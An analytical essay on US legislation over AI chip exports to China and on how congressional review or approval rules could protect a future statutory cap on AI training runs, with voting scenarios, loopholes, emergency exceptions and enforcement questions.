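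Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, and Commerce sends the application to Congress on March 1, 2027. By then, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. The table compares Krishnamoorthi's bill with Mast's bill under its original voting procedure.

| What Congress does | AI OVERWATCH Act | No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act |
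|---|---|---|
| Takes no vote | Commerce may issue the license on March 31 | No sale |
| One chamber opposes the sale and the other supports it | Commerce may issue the license on March 31 | No sale |
| 259 representatives and 56 senators oppose the sale | Trump vetoes the resolution and the sale survives | No sale |
| Two-thirds of each chamber oppose the sale and override a veto within the 30 days | No sale | No sale |
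| Both chambers support the sale | Commerce may issue the license on March 31 | The sale may proceed if Congress passes the approval resolution |

Under Mast's bill, Democrats could not block a sale on their own, even if all of them in both chambers opposed it. They would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override Trump. This is possible, since eleven Republican senators voted to keep sanctions on Rusal in 2019, but those senators knew they were not yet voting to override a president of their own party.

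Under Krishnamoorthi's bill, the Democratic majority in either chamber could stop the sale by declining to vote on it. Forty-one senators could also stop it by refusing to end debate, unless the law limited debate on approval resolutions.

Mast's original text also leaves too little time for an override. It gives Congress 30 days to enact a resolution and, unlike section 216, doesn't extend the wait during a veto. If both chambers opposed the hypothetical sale and sent Trump their resolution on March 22, he would have until April 2 to veto it. He could let Commerce issue the license on March 31 and then veto the resolution, so some of the chips might leave the country before Congress overrode him. A longer fixed review period would solve this.

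Krishnamoorthi's bill would in practice come close to a ban. Commerce approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, and Congress would probably have had to pass dozens of separate resolutions before they could all receive their chips. But the law would expire after three years, and exports could then again go ahead without Congress's approval. To enact the bill, supporters would also have to overcome Trump's veto. Lau and colleagues don't list it among the chip bills in the November talks on the defense bill.

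### The arguments over selling chips

Mast compares advanced chips to weapons. He argues that Congress, which has reviewed arms sales since 1976, should also review technology that can run military command systems, surveillance and cyberattacks. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he said companies such as Alibaba and Tencent help the Chinese Communist Party spy on the United States.

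Supporters also want to preserve the American lead in computing power. FDD Action cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. But the cap in Commerce's January rule would allow less than a third of that number.

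A smaller sale could still matter. McGuire thinks the rule's safeguards would not stop the Chinese military from using the chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that officials would struggle to verify the certifications. Once the chips are in China, a buyer could send them elsewhere.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the committee vote, argued that China should run its AI on American hardware. He believed strict controls pushed Chinese customers toward Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which reduced American companies' revenue and U.S. leverage. Opponents of the bill also pointed out that Nvidia's most powerful chips would remain off limits anyway, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang publicly opposed the bill, which would close off a market worth tens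 of billions of dollars as Nvidia released new chips.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues against the restrictions by comparing them to past export controls on satellites. In 1998, he voted to regulate commercial satellites as weapons after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He fears that restricting AI chips will help Huawei in the same way, and notes that it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

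Those figures show that Huawei is growing, but not that new export restrictions would help it. It grew while the United States was offering to license H200 sales and after Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips. The satellite law also applied the same controls worldwide, whereas Mast's bill would make it easier for approved American cloud companies to install chips in allied countries.

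Beijing's behavior is also a problem for Sacks's argument. If China is determined to replace American chips, selling it H200s may give its AI companies more computing power without making them dependent for long. Wei Shaojun, the vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". Mast's original bill would require the director of national intelligence to assess whether access to American chips would lead China to reduce its own efforts. That provision is sensible because Sacks's case largely depends on the answer.

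Sacks also objected to giving Congress more control, replying "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. But the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the president's authority to license these exports comes from laws Congress passed. Congress can attach conditions to that authority, as long as it does not revive the legislative veto.

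Under the bill, the administration would decide whether to license a sale, and Jeffries could at most help to block it. Some opponents misunderstood the review or misrepresented it. Shortly before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the bill, and several claimed it would let Jeffries "greenlight" chip sales to China.

### Khawam's doubts about formal review

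Khawam thinks 30 days is too short for Congress to evaluate a complicated sale. For arms sales, committee staff do most of the evaluation during confidential consultations before the formal notice. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the formal notice but can't create the informal consultations, which depend on both branches wanting them to work. He doubts that an administration opposed to the bill would cooperate.

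Without early consultation, Congress might have to either let a sale proceed before understanding the details or try to block it on incomplete information. Khawam doesn't recommend writing committee holds into law, partly because binding holds could be unconstitutional and partly because confidentiality and flexibility make the present system useful.

His criticism is persuasive, especially after the administration bypassed a hold on arms for Israel in 2025. But formal notice would still give Congress new information. Mast released the records of the approved Chinese sales on November 19, six months after the date they covered. Under Mast's bill, two committees would have received the buyers' names and the number of chips before each approval.

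Khawam also questions the outright ban on the most powerful chips. He prefers notice and review, with informal holds but no emergency waiver, because technology changes and Congress may fail to repeal a ban after the reasons for it no longer apply.

This alternative would work well with a president who respected congressional objections. A president who didn't could usually go ahead with exports despite the review, whereas he couldn't waive the bill's ban. Khawam recognizes that the bill's drafters probably chose the ban because they didn't trust the administration to cooperate. The ban makes sense if the main danger is that Trump will sell China better chips before he leaves office, but less sense as a permanent policy.

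### No limits on American developers

The AI OVERWATCH Act would not require an American company to test a model, delay its release or use less computing power to train it. The bill's certifications on domestic supply and installed computing power, and its strategy for winning the AI race, are meant to help the United States stay ahead. If the bill kept chips from going to China, American developers might be able to buy more of them.

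Some of those developers therefore have a commercial as well as a security reason to support export controls. Khawam notes that Chinese AI companies compete with American ones and would benefit from Nvidia's hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling the chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The restrictions could also make it harder for a president to negotiate limits on AI with China. A president might want to offer chips in return for verifiable limits on Chinese AI development. Under the January version of Mast's bill, he could offer H200s after a review period, but he would need a new law to offer Blackwells while the thresholds were locked, even if China accepted strict limits. FDD Action, however, argues that writing the controls into law would strengthen the American negotiating position and stop Beijing from using each summit to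 undo them.

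## How a review period could protect limits on AI development

As of early December 2026, no federal statute limits how capable an AI system an American company may build, and no US agreement with China does either, so a review period would have nothing to protect yet. If Congress adopts a limit, it could also require the president to report any plan to relax it and wait for a vote. If Congress could only disapprove, the review would probably delay a determined president by about two months. If the president needed Congress's approval, the limit would be much safer, but the United States might have to keep a limit that a rival was breaking.

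### The limits that exist today

Federal law restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but not what American companies may train on them. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that states have started writing their own rules "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came a little closer to a federal limit. It required developers to tell the government about training any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He didn't have to notify Congress or wait, because no statute imposed the requirement.

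The main commitment now in force is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, and none of these four commitments caps the size of a training run. The accord does allow for the possibility of future regulation, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

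*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire their outside auditors. It also says that the administration already in effect approves advanced models before release. If so, this approval seems to be an executive practice, which Trump could end as easily as he ended Biden's order.

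The US–China talks have produced even less. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

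After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how the two militaries use AI, but not what companies develop. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

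### Bills that would create limits

Several bills in Congress go further than the accord. Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest to be the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most other rules would not take effect for 18 months.

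Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in June, would let the Commerce secretary suspend development that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause development of advanced AI until a new federal agency exists, and Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

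Nobody appears to have proposed a congressional review period for relaxing any of these limits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the pending bills but describes no such review period, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in their comparison of the three leading bills.

A review period could fit most easily into a law like the SAFE AI Act. CAISI would set limits, and the administration would have to notify Congress before loosening them. But the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, allows CAISI to set limits without requiring it to. An administration that disliked limits could decline to set any, and Congress would have nothing to review. To prevent this, Congress would need to write at least a basic limit into the statute.

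Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could halt a dangerous model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That requirement would protect developers from hasty restrictions, whereas a review period would make existing restrictions harder to relax.

### The problem of direction

INARA would be a poor model for protecting an AI limit. Sanctions restrict a rival, so a president makes a concession by lifting them. In an agreement to limit AI, the United States makes its concession by restricting itself. A law that reviews concessions to a rival would therefore make the AI limit harder to adopt and would not stop a later president from dropping it.

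If INARA covered agreements on AI as well as nuclear programs, Trump would probably have had to send Congress the Shenzhen understanding on military AI within five days and defend it, because the law's definition of an agreement includes commitments that aren't legally binding. But the law would not require a report if his successor decided to let AI start military operations without a human. Likewise, it did not require Trump to report his withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018.

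The review period might not make an agreement to cap private training runs much harder to adopt, because Congress would probably have to pass a new statute to impose the cap on American companies anyway. But if the president could carry out a commitment alone, such as a limit on military use, a review before entry gives opponents an extra chance to stop it.

To protect a limit on AI development, Congress should instead review decisions to relax it. A president could accept the limit under ordinary law, and the notice and waiting period would apply only when he or a successor wanted to relax it.

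Reviews of chip exports complicate this further, because the United States might want to trade chips for Chinese limits on AI. China would presumably want better chips than Nvidia's H200s, since Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them as it tried to build its own. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of more powerful chips, so a president would probably need a new law to offer them.

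The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues the opposite in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He expects tighter export controls to strengthen the American position if the United States ever seeks an AI treaty with China. He may be right, since the United States would gain little in a negotiation by offering China chips it can already buy. But the controls help in bargaining only if a president can credibly offer to relax them. Congress could keep the ban and promise a quick vote on any chip sale that formed part of a verified agreement to limit AI.

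### The 2023 law on leaving NATO

Congress has already limited the president's power to leave the treaty that created NATO. Section 1250A of the defense authorization act for 2024, which Biden signed in December 2023, forbids a president to suspend, end or withdraw from the treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. The president must also notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before acting, and officials can't spend federal money to support a withdrawal that breaks these rules. Tim Kaine, who helped write INARA, sponsored the measure with Marco Rubio.

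Because the NATO law requires approval, a president can't win by finding 34 senators to sustain a veto.

It is unclear whether the law would hold up in court. No president has tested it by trying to leave, and the Constitution sets out how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he needed Congress's consent.

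A milder law has already failed. Congress had required 120 days' notice before the United States could announce its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The first Trump administration announced the withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. That September, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the notice period was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's power over treaties. The United States left the treaty in November.

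A statutory cap on AI training should be easier to defend. The Open Skies opinion rested on the president's authority to conduct diplomacy and end treaties, and he has no comparable authority to excuse American companies from a domestic statute. A president might be able to leave the agreement with China, but the companies would still have to obey the cap. Congress should state this in the law, because otherwise an administration could argue that the cap ended with the agreement.

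Congress could also deny the president any power to lift the cap. He would then need a new law, as he would under an approval rule. The main difference is that an approval rule guarantees him a prompt vote, which matters if a rival may have cheated.

### A training cap under two rules

Suppose that in 2027 Congress limits every training run to 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The law carries out an agreement in which China accepts the same cap. It lets the president lift the American cap if China breaks the agreement, but he must first send Congress his plan and the evidence.

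On February 1, 2028, the president reports that China has secretly trained a larger model. China denies it, and members of Congress disagree about the evidence. In the end, 58 senators and 262 representatives want to keep the cap, slightly more than the majorities Democrats will have from January 2027.

Both versions of the law in this example have a fast track that forces the measure out of committee after 10 days and avoids a cloture vote in the Senate. Under the disapproval rule, the president must wait through a fixed 60-day review period.

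| Date in 2028 | Disapproval rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | The president gives notice that he will lift the cap | The president asks Congress to let him lift the cap |
| February 17 | The Senate votes 58–42 to block him | The Senate rejects his request, 42–58 |
| February 24 | The House votes 262–173 to block him | The House doesn't need to vote |
| March 8 | He vetoes the resolution | The cap remains |
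| March 14 | The Senate votes 58–42 to override, nine votes short | The cap remains |
| April 2 | Companies may exceed the cap | The cap remains |

Under the disapproval rule, the president still prevails after six weeks of debate and votes, because 42 senators support him and he needs only 34 to sustain a veto. Without the fast track, those 42 could have filibustered the resolution, as Democrats did for Obama, and he would not have needed to veto it.

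Under the approval rule, the president has to persuade Congress to end the cap, and he can ask again if his evidence improves. If the evidence convinces both chambers on the first day, they can approve the request immediately, so the cap can end without a 60-day wait. The disapproval rule could be as quick only if it let Congress end the review period early.

The approval rule matters most once support for the cap has fallen. Trump opposes broad limits on AI, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to enact the cap over his veto. The same votes could override his veto of a disapproval resolution, but some of those members will later retire, lose elections or change their minds. A disapproval rule protects the cap only while about two-thirds of each chamber will vote to keep it, but an approval rule protects it as long as a majority in either chamber wants to keep it.

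That protection is much weaker when the president's party controls both chambers, as in 2025 and 2026, because the president might win approval on a party-line vote. Congress could keep the 60-vote cloture threshold for approval resolutions, which would let 41 senators preserve the cap. But those 41 could also preserve it after China had plainly broken the agreement. A simple majority seems more sensible if the main purpose is to make the president prove his case, but Congress should keep the 60-vote threshold if it mainly fears that a future majority will abandon the limit too easily.

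No approval rule can stop a later Congress from repealing the whole law, although opponents of repeal could then use the filibuster.

### What two months means in AI development

The 61 days between February 1 and April 2 are long enough for some useful safety work. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop stronger ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also said Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend).

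A review period would last about as long as the pause Amodei suggested, but it would happen only once, before the cap ended, while his pause would apply to each powerful new model. Companies could also spend the review period buying chips and planning larger training runs instead of making existing models safer.

The wait does more harm if China really has cheated. One common measure of AI progress is how long it takes for the length of tasks AI systems can complete to double. If this takes four months, close to several estimates from 2026, a rival that kept up that pace would have systems that could complete tasks about 41 percent longer by the end of a 61-day review. If the doubling time fell to two months, the tasks would be twice as long.

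OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Faster progress makes the choice harder, because more can go wrong in two months whether the United States keeps the cap or lifts it on false evidence.

These figures probably overstate the harm from the review itself. Even after the cap ends, a company needs chips, electricity, data and usually months of training to complete a huge training run. The law could let companies prepare during the review but not start the run. This would speed up the American response without permitting anything irreversible, though opponents would reasonably worry that companies with idle new data centers would press harder for permission to use them.

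### What counts as relaxing the cap

A president can often get around a limit without repealing it. In 2024, Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law. On January 20, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended that order during 2025.

A review law that covered only repeal would miss this. So would a law with a fixed list like section 216's. INARA's ban on declining to apply sanctions is a better model. An AI law should cover any official act or deliberate failure to act that lets a company exceed the cap, including:

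- a waiver or exemption, even for one company
- a higher threshold or a new way of counting operations
- a narrower definition of a training run
- a settlement that lets a company continue a violation
- a decision not to investigate or punish known violations

The definition of a training run could create an especially large loophole. A company might train a model to just below the cap, then continue and call the next stage "refinement," or it might divide the work among several companies. The statutory cap should cover all the computation that goes into a model and its direct descendants. Otherwise, officials could relax the cap through technical guidance that few members of Congress would notice.

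Congress should also be careful about borrowing definitions from the executive branch. On the day Trump signed the White House accord, he ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. If a law used that definition to decide which models it covered, a later president could narrow the law's coverage by changing the definition. Any change that exempted a model should trigger review.

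Even an unchanged cap will become looser over time, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity reflects a model's abilities more closely than computation does, but officials could measure it only after some training, and companies might find ways to score badly deliberately. Whatever measure Congress chooses, regulators should be able to tighten the limit without a review period.

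Presidents are unlikely to report that they have stopped enforcing the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could inspect enforcement and publish any large violation the Commerce Department had left unpunished. Its report could trigger a fast vote on a joint resolution ordering the department to act. The president could veto that resolution, but he could no longer hide the lack of enforcement.

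Companies may also obey a law that the president promises not to enforce. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks after Trump's order, until the attorney general reportedly assured them in writing that they wouldn't face penalties. An AI statute could make such assurances useless by protecting companies only if the limits are lawfully relaxed and by giving later administrations at least ten years to collect penalties. Companies would then have to consider whether a later president might enforce the law.

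### Fast votes and secret evidence

The fast track should let a minority of members in either chamber introduce a resolution and get it out of committee, and let a simple majority in the Senate end debate. These features are spread across earlier review laws, and neither the arms sales law nor section 216 has all of them.

Evidence of Chinese cheating would probably be secret, since it might come from a spy, an intercepted message or satellite images of a data center. The president could show Congress selected parts and claim that he couldn't reveal the rest. Members would then have the same complaint they had about the Treasury during the Rusal review.

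Congress could require the director of national intelligence to send a classified assessment with the president's notice. The assessment should state how confident each intelligence agency is, record any disagreement, and explain whether China could have an innocent reason for the activity. All members should be able to read it in a secure room. A shorter public version should describe the alleged breach without revealing how the government learned of it. In the imagined case, the review period would start only when Congress had both documents, so an incomplete report would delay the president.

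Even with full access, most members couldn't judge whether a pattern of electricity use showed a forbidden training run. They would need staff with the right clearances and technical knowledge before the crisis began. Khawam has a similar concern about reviews of chip exports. Secrecy would also weaken the public pressure that a vote is supposed to create, because a senator might not be able to tell voters why the president's evidence didn't persuade her.

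### Emergencies

An AI law with an emergency exception as broad as the one for arms sales would give little protection against a president who had decided to lift the cap, because he could call a rival's progress an emergency in almost any year.

But a law with no exceptions could be reckless. The United States might discover that China was close to training a model that could disable American power grids. Waiting two months for a review to end, or indefinitely for an approval vote, might then be worse than breaking the cap.

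Temporary relief from a limit on AI development would be harder to reverse than temporary sanctions relief. The Treasury could stop most Iranian oil sales by revoking its license. But if the government lets a company exceed the training cap for 15 days, the company keeps whatever model it has produced afterward. Officials can order the company to stop using the model, but someone may already have copied or stolen it.

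A narrow exception could allow a training run above the cap only after an intelligence finding that China had exceeded it, and only up to the size of the Chinese run. The company would have to keep the model in a secure facility and couldn't release it or use it to develop other models until Congress approved. The permission would expire after 30 days, and if Congress hadn't acted by then, the government would have to seal or delete the model. This would let the United States start responding without ending the limit for everyone.

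The exception would still be open to abuse, especially if intelligence officials felt pressure to make the finding. A secret model in a secure facility would also do little to reassure China, which might respond with a larger training run of its own.

### Who could go to court

A plaintiff with standing might be easier to find than in the case of Iran sanctions. If the administration quietly let one company exceed the cap, its competitors could argue that they were losing customers because they had obeyed the law, which is a direct commercial injury. If the administration lifted the cap for everyone, though, competitors would benefit too and might have no reason to sue.

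Suing the government over its failure to enforce a law is difficult. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally let the agency decide whether to enforce. Congress could avoid part of this problem by letting an injured competitor sue the company that broke the cap. A judge could then order that company to stop training, and wouldn't have to tell the executive branch how to use its investigators.

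Congress could also let employees report violations and receive part of any penalty, as it does for fraud against the government. They would often know about a forbidden run long before an outside auditor did. Their evidence would be most useful if the law protected them from dismissal and let them speak to Congress.

These lawsuits could take longer than the training run, so the statute should require a fast hearing and let a judge order an immediate pause. A competitor might then use a weak lawsuit to interrupt a lawful project. Requiring some technical evidence before the judge could order the pause would reduce that risk.

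### Party loyalty and industry lobbying

Members of Congress might vote with their party instead of judging the evidence, though public concern about AI is less partisan than opinion on Obama's Iran deal was. Wiblin says that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He says Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action.

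That support might not survive a direct conflict with a Republican president. Hawley and Kennedy opposed Trump on Rusal but didn't insist on reviewing his Iran memorandum. A senator who supports limits on AI in general can still accept a president's claim that China has cheated. Survey experiments suggest that objections in Congress can reduce a president's support somewhat, but fear of primary voters may keep members of his own party from objecting.

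Industry lobbying is another problem, although AI companies don't all want the same thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Pachocki's proposal for common limits on development, and Amodei wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. A company may support a cap while it worries about falling behind, then seek an exemption once it has spent billions of dollars on a data center it can't fully use under the cap. Hashim and colleagues expect the AI industry to spend far more on the 2028 elections than it did on the midterms.

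A disapproval process makes lobbying easier, because companies with a friendly president need to persuade only 34 senators to sustain a veto, instead of majorities in both chambers. But the public notice would give safety groups and whistleblowers time to respond, whereas a company could otherwise negotiate a private exemption with a few officials. Companies could still take the simpler route of stopping Congress from adopting the cap at all.

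### Harder to leave, harder to adopt

Presidents and members of Congress may reject a limit if they think they could never get out of it. A president willing to try a two-year cap might veto one that he could lift only with both chambers' permission. A senator might accept the agreement with China but worry that the next Congress would be too divided to respond to cheating. So an approval rule could protect an existing limit but make Congress less likely to adopt one in the first place.

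The rule might make China more willing to agree, however. Chinese leaders watched Trump leave the Iran deal in 2018 without asking Congress. They would have more reason to accept burdensome limits if an American president couldn't withdraw on his own authority. The United States would want similar assurance from China, but Xi faces no independent legislature, so copying the American voting procedure there would accomplish nothing. Inspections or limits on chips might have to provide that assurance instead.

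Congress could make the cap expire after two or three years and require the president to get its approval to relax it before then. Members would be less afraid of being trapped in a bad agreement, and they could adjust the threshold as technology changed. But a president who wanted to end the cap could wait until it was due to expire and veto any extension.
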